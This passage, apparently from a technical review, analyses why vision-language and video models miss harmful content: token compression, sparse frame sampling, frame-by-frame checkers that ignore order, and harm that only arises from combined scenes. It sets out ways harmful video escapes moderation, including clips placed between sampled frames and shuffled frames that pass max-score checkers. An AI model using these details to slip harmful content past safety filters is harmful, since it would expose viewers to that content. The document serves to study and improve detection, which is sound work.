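A low reconstruction error is good evidence that most of the information survived, but a high error doesn't prove that it was lost. On COCO, the average errors were 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues had rescaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation, so a network that ignored the tokens and always produced the average vector should score about 1. Qwen2.5-VL's reconstructor scored 1.069 on all five datasets where they tried it, so it had apparently learned nothing useful. The tokens must still contain information about the image, because Qwen2.5-VL itself uses them to answer detailed questions.

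The choice of reconstructor also made a large difference for LLaVA. In a comparison of designs with the same connector, a simple network with 27 million weights had an error of about 0.05, while a transformer with 40 million weights had an error of about 0.23. Li and colleagues used the simple design for LLaVA and transformers for the other two models, so their ranking of the three reflects the reconstructors as well as the connectors. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two effects.

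Comparisons within one model are more informative because the reconstructor stays the same. Idefics2's captions scored 66.1 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, for the quarter of COCO images with the lowest reconstruction error, and 40.8 for the quarter with the highest. LLaVA answered VizWiz questions less accurately when the error was high in the patches that contained the answer. In one photograph, it misread an 8 as 18, and patches of that number were among the ten with the highest error. Real information loss would produce this pattern, but so could unusual or blurry patches that are hard both to reconstruct and to read. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship.

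### Encoders that outperform the whole model

The evidence that models leave visual information unused is stronger. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) attached four image encoders separately to the same language model, Vicuna, using a connector like LLaVA's. They trained only the connector, so each encoder was the same on its own and inside the full model. They then compared each encoder alone with the full model on six tasks that require careful looking but little outside knowledge. For most tasks, they read the encoder's answer by comparing vectors, without any training, but for depth they trained a small extra network.

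These are the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. The last column is the full model's accuracy when it received a blank image.

| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
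| Decide which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match paintings by style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

The encoder alone outperformed the full model on every task, as did the other three encoders. On several tasks, the full model did no better than it did with a blank image, and its distribution of answer letters was similar in both cases.

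The connector could have lost the information, so Fu and colleagues repeated the readout at each layer of the connector and backbone. The readout's accuracy generally held up, with some sharp drops at the very last layer. They also tested whether a better prompt would help by training up to ten extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task, but task accuracy barely improved.

The comparison favours the encoder somewhat. In the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues located the marked points and compared the vectors there, whereas the full model had to find the red circles and letters in the picture. Vicuna had also never learned to work with image tokens, because its weights stayed frozen. But Fu and colleagues found similar gaps in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder for use in the full model.

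Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured where accuracy falls along the way. They trained linear probes on the output of the encoder and of the connector, checked them with shuffled labels, and compared them with the model's written answers. For the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, the results were:

| Task | Encoder probe | Connector probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
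| Recognise common objects | 98.0% | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Recognise dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 27.3% |
| Count one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Tell above, below, left and right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dogs and birds, the tokens clearly contained far more information than the model used in its answers. The probes did have an advantage, since they were trained on labelled examples of exactly those species. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the model had too little training on these categories, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. Enlarging the backbone from 7 to 34 billion weights in the newer LLaVA-NeXT raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, still well below the connector probe, which stayed near 87%.

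In the last row, the probes missed spatial information that was in the image tokens. The 7B model was right 63% of the time and the 13B model 74%, while Vicuna without the image got 25.6%, so the models must have drawn on that information. Chandhok and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the encoder had lost much of the spatial arrangement. Their probes probably missed it because they averaged all the patch vectors before probing them, which blurs the information about position that this task needs. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) also found that backbones can make good use of poor-looking vectors. When they limited how much context the image vectors contained, the backbone largely recovered the lost performance.

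Average accuracies can hide whether the encoder and the model fail on the same images, so Liu, Kamath and colleagues compared them question by question. On a test of visual similarity, the model answered 20.7% of the questions wrongly, and its internal image vectors gave the right answer to nearly all of those (18.5% of all questions). On art style, the model was wrong on 46.2% of the questions, and the vectors were right on most of those (33.3% of all questions). The art style result is weaker than it looks, because each question had two options and random guessing on the ones the model missed would have given the right answer to about 23% of all questions.

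Further evidence comes from changing how the backbone processes the tokens, without training it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that deeper layers often attend to the right part of an image even when the answer is wrong. Attention alone does not prove that the tokens there contain the needed detail, but masking the rest of the image inside the backbone raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, and masking cannot add information to the tokens. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports a 6% gain for LLaVA-1.5 from giving the image more influence on each word of the answer, which is about the gain others had obtained by adding a second encoder.

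### Fine-tuning as a test

The most relevant test for safety training, which Billa applied to Ultravox, is to fine-tune only the backbone on the missing skill and then try it on new inputs. For images, a second run with blank pictures checks whether the model has just learned which answers are common.

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the backbone in turn on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million weights each time. Training the backbone helped most on most tasks. It also reduced the model's tendency to favour certain answer letters. When the task was to match points between two views, the distance between the letters the model chose and the correct ones fell from 0.49 to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the connector reduced it only to 0.36, and training the encoder did not reduce it. The odd-object-out task improved less.

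In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that such failures happen because models convert what they see into words and then compare the words. They split a set of matching questions into 11,362 about object parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and 11,792 about parts without one, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason in writing before answering, it got 65.3% of the named parts right, close to a probe's 68.6%. For unnamed parts, it got 47.9%, compared with 61.6% for the probe.

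The gap was larger for random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B picked which of four squiggles matched a given one with 29.0% accuracy, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while a probe reached 74.2%. Shahgir and colleagues then taught the model arbitrary names for the squiggles, using tasks that didn't involve matching them between images. Its matching accuracy rose to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, such as "brick", and to 62.8% with random strings of characters.

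Training on the matching task itself worked even better. After 1,000 pairs of images, accuracy was 99.3% on squiggles like those in training and 98.7% on a separate set of new ones. Accuracy also rose from 36.8% to 99.0% on small mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, and from 41.1% to 60.4% on unfamiliar faces. Memorised names could not explain these results, since the new shapes had no names. On the most complex squiggles, though, accuracy reached only 61.4%.

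The fine-tuned model distinguished nearly all of the squiggle pairs, although someone relying on the original probe might have concluded that the model could not tell about a quarter of them apart. Shahgir and colleagues do not specify which parts of the model they trained, so some of the gain beyond 74.2% could have come from changes to the encoder.

In other cases the encoder does seem to be the obstacle. When *VLM4VLA* (2026) adapted vision-language models to control robots, freezing the encoder cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on one benchmark from 46.75 to 25.5, even though the rest of the model was still trainable. The 3B version scored 48 with everything trainable, so a larger backbone did not make up for a frozen encoder. The encoder may have discarded details that matter for handling objects, or stored them in a form the backbone could not learn to read from the available data.

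Which part needs training depends on the task. In *VisGym* (2026), a set of interactive visual tasks, most tasks gained more from training the backbone, but a puzzle about zooming in on an image gained mainly from training the encoder. Even for fine distinctions such as recognising species, the backbone isn't the only limit. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a better encoder added 4.5 points, provided the connector had first been trained separately. That gain is small compared with the 60-point gap between probe and answer in LLaVA-1.5.

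### Diagnosing a reported blind spot

The following steps test why a model reliably misses some kind of harmful detail. The first takes the least effort and is the only one that can prove the information was lost.

1. **Compare the tokens.** Make two inputs that differ only in the detail, such as a video with and without a four-second assault, and compare everything that reaches the backbone. If it is exactly the same, the detail is lost for that pair and no further test is necessary. If it differs, the difference may still be too small or irregular to use.

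2. **Probe the tokens.** Take the tokens after all compression, keep their positions, and test the probe on new inputs. Report detections and false alarms separately, since overall accuracy says little when harmful inputs are rare. If the probe succeeds where the model fails, the information is unused. If the model fails only after pruning, try correcting the attention weights before training anything.

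3. **Fine-tune the backbone.** If the probe fails, freeze everything before the backbone and train on a few thousand examples, with a second run on blank inputs for comparison. Success on new inputs again means that the information was there.

4. **Change what comes before the backbone.** If fine-tuning fails too, train the encoder and connector, or change the token budget. An improvement means that the old tokens either lacked the detail or held it in a form too hard to learn. It is often impossible to tell which, but the remedy is the same. Try smaller budgets as well as larger ones: in *SemVink* (2025), models could recognise content hidden in a picture when it covered 6 or 10 consecutive tokens, but not when it covered 666.

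## Frame sampling in video and the harm it misses

Safety training cannot teach a model to catch a harmful event that falls entirely between two sampled frames. The best-known experiment on the subject found far more missed harm than simple arithmetic predicts from these gaps, so the models must have overlooked a lot of harm in the frames they did receive.

### The chance that a clip escapes

Suppose a system takes one frame every s seconds, and a harmful clip lasts d seconds. Let u be the time between the last frame before the clip and the start of the clip. If the clip is equally likely to start at any moment, u is equally likely to have any value between 0 and s. The clip escapes if it ends before the next frame, which means that u + d < s. The chance of this is (s − d)/s, or zero if the clip is at least as long as the gap:

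P(escape) = max(0, 1 − d/s)

| Video | Frames taken | Gap between frames | A 4-second clip escapes | A 1-minute clip escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 16 | 8 seconds | 50% | 0% |
| One hour | 16 | 240 seconds | 98% | 75% |
| One hour | 32 | 116 seconds | 97% | 48% |
| Any length | 1 per second | 1 second | 0% | 0% |

At one frame per second, only clips shorter than a second can escape, and a half-second clip does so half the time.

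If the number of frames is fixed, doubling the length of the video halves the chance of catching a short clip. Cao and colleagues say the risk of omission grows exponentially with length, but the formula shows slower growth. Their own simulation agrees with the formula. They placed clips at random in a 2,000-frame video 10,000 times, and 16 evenly spaced frames never included more than one frame from any clip shorter than 6% of the video. The gap between sampled frames is about 6.7% of the video, so a clip shorter than that cannot contain two sampled frames.

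The formula assumes that the clip's position is independent of the positions of the sampled frames. If the provider starts sampling at a random moment, this holds even for uploads designed to avoid detection.

Denser sampling makes the backbone more likely to receive some evidence of harm, but that evidence remains an equally small part of what it receives, which the formula doesn't show. A four-second clip makes up one thirtieth of a two-minute video, so on average it also makes up about one thirtieth of the sampled frames, whether the system takes 16 or 120.

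### Near-total omission in five models

Cao and colleagues took 200 ordinary videos and added violent, criminal or pornographic footage in three ways. In the first, they replaced part of the video with a four-second harmful clip. In the second, they played harmful footage in a corner throughout the video, covering 4% of the picture. In the third, they laid it over every frame as a half-transparent overlay. They chose the settings so that a person would clearly see the material.

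They then asked five open models from 2024 whether each video contained violence, crime or pornography, depending on what they had added. The omission rate is the share of videos for which a model answered no. These are the averages over the three kinds of content:

| Model | Four-second clip | Corner picture | Overlay on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 100% | 71% | 100% |
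| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 93% | 79% | 76% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 97% | 99% | 93% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The models did badly even though the question named the kind of harm to look for. A user who asks only for a summary gives the model less help.

### Sampling explains only part of it

Cao and colleagues attribute the omitted clips mainly to sparse sampling. But with 16 frames sampled from a two-minute video, half of all four-second clips should appear in at least one frame. A model that detected every harmful frame it received would therefore have an omission rate of 50%, well below the observed 93–100%.

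The models' usual frame counts give an estimate of how many omissions sampling can explain. VideoLLaMA2 takes 8 or 16 frames. With 16 frames from a two-minute video, sampling skips 50% of the clips, so an omission rate of 97% means the model also missed 94% of the clips that were sampled. With 8 frames, sampling skips 77%, and the model missed 87% of the rest. ShareGPT4Video takes 16 frames but chooses them by content, so the formula applies only roughly. The LLaVA-NeXT-Video models can take 4 to 64 frames. Sampling could explain most of their omissions at 4 frames and none at 64.

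LLaVA-Video gives the clearest evidence that frame sampling doesn't explain all the omissions. It normally takes one frame per second, so it would sample at least one frame from any four-second clip, yet its omission rate was 95%. In the overlay condition, the harmful footage was in every frame, and omission rates across all five models were still 76–100%.

A model that always answers no would also have an omission rate of 100%, whatever the video shows. LLaVA-Video-7B did not do this, because its omission rate fell below 20% for all three kinds of content when Cao and colleagues enlarged the corner picture to a quarter of the frame. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered no for every video with a clip or an overlay, but yes for 59% of those with pornography in the corner. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video hardly responded to a larger picture or a more opaque overlay. Their results look much like those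 of a model that nearly always answers no, so they are weak evidence about whether the information was lost.

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. When a model answered yes, Cao and colleagues asked it to describe the harm and say when it occurred. In the examples they give, the models always got the time wrong, sometimes giving one after the end of the video. They also often described harmless footage or things that never appeared.

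LLaVA-Video missed at least some of the harm because it didn't use information its image encoder had captured. On the same inputs, the encoder alone identified harmful videos more often than the full model did, much as in the encoder comparisons described earlier.

In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish "omission", where the harm is never sampled, from "suppression", where it is sampled but has no effect on the answer. Suppression therefore includes both information lost after sampling and information that reaches the language model but goes unused. They replaced VideoLLaMA2 with the newer VideoLLaMA3. They then tested eleven defences that clean up the sampled frames, for example by removing noise, across 825 combinations of model, defence, type of attack and kind of content. In most combinations, the models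 detected fewer than 10% of the harmful videos, and often none.

None of these defences can restore a frame that the system never sampled. But they also failed when the harm was in every frame, and the choice of defence mattered less than the model, the type of attack or the kind of content. Zhu and colleagues removed the token-compression stage and so traced part of this failure to compression within the frames, which weakens small regions.

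Models may also leave out events because they don't fit the rest of the video. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) inserted clips from one video into another to make 9,000 combined videos. Each clip was 12.5% to 50% as long as the original video, so that frame sampling would not skip it. Open models still left more than half of the inserted events out of their descriptions. But they also left out at least half of the original events, so they may have omitted many of the inserted events just because their descriptions were incomplete in general. Lee and colleagues also asked yes/no questions in pairs with opposite correct answers, and counted a model as correct only if it answered both correctly. A model that always answers no would score zero, which makes this test a useful addition to the design of Cao and colleagues.

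### What newer models do with sparse frames

These near-total omission rates come from older models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which developers inserted one striking frame into a long video, sampled the video at one frame per second, and asked a question about the inserted frame. The largest model answered correctly every time for videos of up to 30 minutes (1,800 frames), and 99.5% of the time for videos of about two hours. Answering such a question is easier than volunteering a warning, because the question directs the model to the frame. But the result shows that a recent model can use a single frame among thousands, whereas LLaVA-Video apparently overlooked several harmful frames out of about a hundred.

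A few frames can also be enough for ordinary short videos. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared several ways of labelling 300 TikTok videos as harmful or harmless. They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.17 with the caption and transcript alone, 0.42 with eight frames added, and 0.38 when given the video file, which cost twice as much as using the eight frames.

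On a larger sample, Gemini flagged a higher share of videos as harmful, by 3 to 12 percentage points, when it received the video files instead of eight frames. Some of the additional flagged videos may contain brief harmful events that the frames missed, but others may be false alarms, and nobody labelled that sample by hand to check. None of the agreement scores is high, so frame sampling is not the only difficulty.

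Newer models still handle missing footage badly. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 100 videos, each with a segment removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct sequence of actions from a list 70% of the time. But its written summaries kept to the visible actions only 38% of the time, and otherwise described events from the missing segment as if the video had shown them. A model that fills gaps this way may confidently describe something harmless where the sampler skipped something harmful.

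### Harm that exists only in motion

Some harm can't be recognized from any single frame. A picture of a person with one leg over a railing could show someone climbing to safety or someone about to jump, and only the order of the frames reveals which.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, studied this problem in services that generate video from text. Such services can check a finished clip by scoring individual frames and blocking the clip if any score is above a threshold. Let h(f) be the harm score of frame f. The score of a clip V with T frames is

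b(V) = max(h(f₁), …, h(f_T))

Shuffling the frames changes the order of these scores but not their maximum, so a clip and its shuffled copy get the same result even if the checker examines every frame. If the checker lets a harmless shuffled copy through, it must also let the harmful original through. The same is true of any checker that averages the frames' vectors without recording their positions.

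Cao, Guo and colleagues then built a checker that examined 8 of the 97 frames in each generated clip. It passed 107 clips that a video model, which processed the frames in order, classified as harmful. Checking all 97 frames revealed an unsafe frame in 35 of those clips (33%), so denser sampling would catch them. In the other 72, every frame passed, so catching them requires a checker that processes the frames in order.

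An experiment tested whether people agreed with the video model by showing 110 participants 61 of the clips and 64 harmless controls. Each participant saw every clip in only one form and rated how harmful it was. A rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a decision to block the clip.

| What participants saw | Clips judged harmful by the model | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|
| Video in its original order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
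| Eight still frames | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

For clips whose frames had all passed the checker, participants blocked single frames 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the controls, a difference well within chance.

The second row of the table shows that participants who saw only eight stills blocked nearly as many clips as those who watched the whole video. For these clips, sparse sampling kept most of the evidence, which was lost when the frames were judged one at a time. The clips are only 97 frames long, though, so eight stills cover them far more closely than 16 frames cover a two-minute video.

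A video language model receives its frames in order, so it avoids the collision, but it may still ignore the order. *INFACT* (2026) measures whether models' answers respond appropriately when researchers shuffle or reverse the frames. VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video scored zero, GPT-5.1 scored 0.40, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72. In the stress tests described above, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano reported nothing unusual in a reversed video of water being poured into a cup, although both identified an artificial blue tint in another video.

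The newer models' higher scores suggest that better training can teach a model to use frame order. Cao, Guo and colleagues also tested a detector that reads frames in order. Given a harmful clip and its shuffled copy, it scored the original higher 74% of the time, while a frame-by-frame checker can do no better than chance. This is a modest result, and the detector was closely related to the model that selected the clips.

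### Harm that comes from the combination

In other videos, harmless parts combine to convey something harmful. For example, a video might make a racist comparison by cutting between two innocent scenes, or by pairing an innocent scene with an innocent soundtrack. To study this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, used AI agents to plan and generate 9,725 short videos, including harmless ones on similar themes. People then checked all the videos.

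In a test with 20 participants, one group watched whole videos and the other saw the separate parts in shuffled order. For videos whose harm came from combining scenes, participants judged 96.25% of the whole videos harmful but only 2.5% of the parts. The results were similar for combinations of picture and sound, and for real videos from social media.

Models released in 2026 do poorly on these videos. The table shows how often they correctly identified harm that came from combining scenes, first with a general moderation prompt and then with a written safety policy.

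| Model | General prompt | With safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7% | 38.3% |

The models correctly passed at least 97% of the harmless videos. A model had to explain the harm correctly as well as detect it, so some failures may be cases where it flagged a video for the wrong reason. On the real videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the general prompt, at 32.8%, but still missed about two thirds of the harm.

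Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B with between 2 and 64 frames. Accuracy rose sharply up to 8 frames, but between 8 and 64 it changed by at most 1.7 percentage points for any model. Increasing the resolution beyond a height of 480 pixels made no difference.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on written explanations of how the parts of each video combined, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and sound reasoning. Detection rose by more than 60 percentage points for the strongest models, with no loss of accuracy on harmless videos. The test was easier because its videos came from the same process as the training videos, but detection also rose sharply on real videos.

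The models missed harm in sampled video, but adding frames made little difference and safety training fixed much of the problem. This is strong evidence that the information survived compression but the models did not use it.

### The cost of better coverage

The most direct way to catch clips that sampling misses is to take more frames. At one frame per second, a two-minute video has 120 frames instead of 16, which means 7.5 times as many visual tokens and about 56 times as much computation for attention between them. An hour of video at that rate has 3,600 frames, or 252,000 tokens at Gemma 4's 70 tokens per frame. That only just fits within the longest sequences the Kimi Team used to train K2.5.

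Query-guided sampling is meant to get more useful information from a small number of frames. Zhu and colleagues explain that these systems take a larger set of candidate frames, score each for relevance to the user's question, and keep the highest-scoring ones. This should help when the user asks about violence. But if the user asks for the recipe in a cooking video, the sampler may drop a violent frame because it is irrelevant to the question. A provider could avoid this by also scoring the frames against a fixed list of harms.

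But the sampler can choose only from its candidate frames. One system described by Cao and colleagues selects 32 frames from 256 candidates. In an hour-long video, the candidates are 14 seconds apart, so a four-second clip falls between them 72% of the time. Some systems also score the candidates with a full video language model, which takes up much of the computation that sampling was meant to save.

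How much extra frames help depends on the videos. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected videos that the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai recommended to simulated teenage accounts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to detect harmful videos from the frames, title, speech and on-screen text, and compared several frame-sampling schemes on 350 test videos, half of them harmful.

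| Scheme | Harmful videos found | False alarms | Time per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video, one frame every 2 seconds (at most 30 frames) | 92.0% | 3.4% | 2.54 s |
| First 10 seconds, one frame every 2 seconds | 91.4% | 4.6% | 1.13 s |
| First 10 seconds, majority vote over four sampling rates | 91.4% | 4.6% | 5.41 s |
| First 10 seconds, harmful if any of the four rates says so | 96.6% | 8.0% | 5.41 s |

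Compared with the single-rate check of the first 10 seconds, the last scheme found 9 more harmful videos, raised 6 more false alarms and took nearly five times as much computing time. This looks like a good trade when half the videos are harmful, as in the test set, but Zhou and colleagues found that only about 6% of the recommended videos were. Out of 100,000 recommended videos, the scheme would find about 310 more harmful ones and wrongly flag about 3,200 more harmless ones, or about ten extra false alarms for each extra harmful video found.

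The first 10 seconds were enough because these short videos tend to be harmful from the start, or have a title or speech that reveals the harm. A system that looks only at the opening would miss an assault 40 seconds in. Training mattered much more than sampling here. Models given only instructions or examples in the prompt found between 8% and 76% of the harmful videos, while fine-tuning raised this to 92%.

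A provider can also start with a check that takes little compute and save heavier checks for suspicious moments. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system that generates video in short chunks and shows each one to the viewer immediately. A small network uses the generator's internal vectors to score each chunk before it becomes a picture. If the score is high enough, a video language model examines the chunk and stops the stream if it finds harm.

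They measured exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the system stops the stream. Each stream had 81 frames.

| Method | Harmful frames shown | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 46.25 | 0 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Image checker on frames, 16 per second | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video model on chunks chosen by the small network | 2.35 | 5.3 |
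| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |

The guided checks did almost as well as checking everything while examining a fifteenth as many frames. On 70 streams that people labelled by hand, they reduced exposure by 92%, from 39.1 frames with random checks to 3.1, while examining about the same number of frames. Raising the image checker's sampling rate from one frame per second to sixteen reduced harmful frames only from 14.20 to 9.36. Even when it examined essentially every frame, the image checker did worse than a video model that examined a few well-chosen chunks in order.

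The advantage was smaller in harder conditions. Nearly all the harmful requests in the main test named the harm, and a simple text filter blocked them so well that viewers saw no harmful frames. When the requests never named the harm, guided checks left 3.26 harmful frames, compared with 6.18 for random checks. An image checker at two frames per second left 2.08, but it examined about twice as many frames. When a harmless request changed to a harmful one partway through the stream, guided checks left 6.63 harmful frames, while checking every chunk left 1.48. The small network apparently reacted too slowly because the generator's internal vectors still reflected the harmless opening.

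This method also depends on access to the generator. An uploaded video comes without the generator's internal vectors, so the first, low-compute check would have to look at the frames themselves. It would need to sample them densely, because the high-compute model never examines a moment that the first check skipped.

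## Resizing, patch pooling and small details

A hazard can also disappear from a frame or photograph that the system keeps. Resizing the image or combining its patches can make a small warning label unreadable, but models also miss many details that remain after both steps.

### Shrinking a warning label

Suppose a photograph of a laboratory bench measures 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. A bottle in it has a warning label 60 pixels tall, with letters 20 pixels tall. If preprocessing shrinks the photograph from height H to height H′, a detail h pixels tall becomes h·H′/H pixels tall. Gemma 4's resizing procedure gives these sizes:

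| Token budget | Photograph after resizing | Label height | Letter height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 | 1,824 × 1,344 | 27 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 280 | 912 × 672 | 13 pixels | 4.5 pixels |
| 70 | 432 × 336 | 7 pixels | 2 pixels |

With 280 tokens, each new pixel replaces about 20 old ones. If letter strokes are 2 pixels wide, even a new pixel that covers the full width of a stroke is less than half ink, so black strokes turn grey and neighbouring strokes run together.

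Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how large letters must be for models to read them. They printed random five-character codes on grey backgrounds of different sizes and found the letter height at which each model read half of the codes correctly. On a background of 1,024 × 768 pixels, every model reached that mark with letters 6 pixels tall or less. On one of 8,000 × 6,000 pixels, Claude Haiku 5.5 needed letters 14.4 pixels tall, which resizing shrank to about 4. A lower resolution setting shrinks that background 1.74 times as much per side, and the model then needed letters 1.73 times as tall, so resizing explains almost all of the difference between the two settings for this model. No model read any codes correctly when the letters were less than half the height it needed. If Gemma 4 reads about as well as these models, the label is borderline legible at 280 tokens and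 probably illegible at 70.

A larger budget helps, but the cost rises steeply. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure an object by the number of tokens it spans per side:

S = m·s/t

An object's size in tokens is S = ms/t, where m is its size in original pixels, s is the factor by which resizing scales it, and t is the width of a token in pixels. The label is 60 pixels tall, s is 0.224 and a Gemma 4 token covers 48 pixels, so the label is 0.28 tokens tall. In tests on simple artificial images, models found half of the objects at values of S ranging from below 0.3 to 1.28. Doubling S takes four times as many tokens. When a model received a whole engineering drawing in 2,500 tokens, some symbols shrank from 74 pixels to 13, or 0.4 tokens. Making those symbols 1.5 tokens wide would take at least 35,000 tokens.

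### Averaging patches and merging them

Suppose the label adds a signal s to one patch vector and nothing to its three neighbours. Averaging the 2 × 2 block gives

(v₁ + s + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4 = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4 + s/4

so the token contains a quarter of the signal. With Gemma 4's blocks of nine patches, it contains a ninth.

Whether a weakened signal is lost depends on its size relative to the noise, since the backbone could multiply the signal by four. If the noise in each patch is independent with standard deviation σ, the average of n patches has noise of σ/√n, and the ratio of signal to noise falls from s/σ to s/(σ√n). For four patches, that is half the original ratio. If the noise is the same in all four patches, as a change in lighting might be, averaging doesn't reduce it and the ratio falls to a quarter.

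Averaging destroys the information about which patch held the signal, so a label in the top left of a block and the same label in the bottom right can produce identical tokens. In practice the loss is smaller, because the encoder has usually already spread information about the label over several patches and because larger objects fill whole blocks. Even the corner pictures in the video experiments, at 4% of the frame, would cover about 23 of LLaVA's 576 patches.

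A learned merge instead multiplies the four joined vectors by a trained matrix, which amounts to giving each patch its own matrix:

z = W₁v₁ + W₂v₂ + W₃v₃ + W₄v₄

Averaging is the special case in which every matrix divides by four, and training can find a better merge. Suppose each patch vector has two numbers and the merged token has four. The merge could keep the first number of every patch unchanged and drop the second. The merged token would then preserve any change a label makes to the first number, along with the label's position, but a label that changes only the second number would be lost.

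Merging four patches into one token can keep everything if the token has at least as many numbers as the four patches together. Qwen2.5-VL's merger reduces 5,120 numbers to 3,584. A single matrix of that size would ignore at least 1,536 independent directions of change in its input. The real merger has two layers, but it can't preserve every possible difference either. Real images don't vary in every possible direction, though, so the trained merger may lose little that matters.

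Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, measured how much information is lost at the 2 × 2 merger in Qwen3.5-9B. They trained probes to identify Chinese characters hidden in images, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.707 before the merger and 0.700 after. After they trained the model to read hidden text, the scores were 0.989 and 0.985. The second pair is better evidence that the merger loses little, because there was a strong signal to lose. But these characters were large, so the result doesn't show what happens to a label that fits inside one patch.

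### How often the pixels are really missing

Zooming in often turns a wrong answer into a right one. A zoom can restore detail that resizing removed, but it also spreads the detail over more tokens and removes the clutter around it. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* They collected questions that three open models answered wrongly from a shrunken image and correctly after receiving a crop from the original. Then they replaced that crop with one from the shrunken image, enlarged to the same size, which contains no new information.

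With images reduced to a seventeenth of their pixels, about a quarter of the width and height, the enlarged crop fixed between 47% and 73% of the failures. Enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. Ge and colleagues also tried several less expensive remedies, such as masking the background, and counted a failure as needing new pixels only if none of them worked:

| Benchmark | Needed new pixels, 17 times fewer pixels | Needed new pixels, 4 times fewer pixels |
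|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects) | 23% | 12% |
| ZoomBench (mixed details) | 41% | 23% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 50% | 23% |

These shares are upper bounds. Testing additional magnifications showed that 68–94% of the failures at the strongest reduction needed no new pixels. Results for small objects were best when they were enlarged to 6 to 12 times their initial size per side, while results for text did not improve beyond 4 times.

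So resizing destroyed the detail in only a minority of these cases. Training the backbone still might not fix the rest, because enlarging a crop runs the encoder again, and the detail may have been in the pixels but not in the first set of tokens. When Ge and colleagues gave the backbone the region's original tokens again, without rerunning the encoder, they fixed only 4–19% of the failures at the strongest reduction. In the other failures, either the encoder had dropped the detail or the backbone had never learned to read it at that size. They didn't train the backbone, so we can't tell which from this experiment.

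### Rewarding a model for finding hazards

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, applied zooming to safety training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They generated 1,200 images, 300 each of chemical, home, industrial and violence hazards, and paired each with a question that sounds harmless. In one image, a student adjusts a microscope behind a bottle with a smudged "HNO3" (nitric acid) label. The user says the liquid is probably just water and asks whether it is fine for rinsing glassware.

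The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could call a zoom tool by writing the coordinates of a rectangle. The tool cropped that rectangle from the original image and returned it as a new input. Training compared the rewards of six attempts at each question. The reward was

R = 0.3·R_evidence + 0.1·R_format + 0.6·R_reasoning

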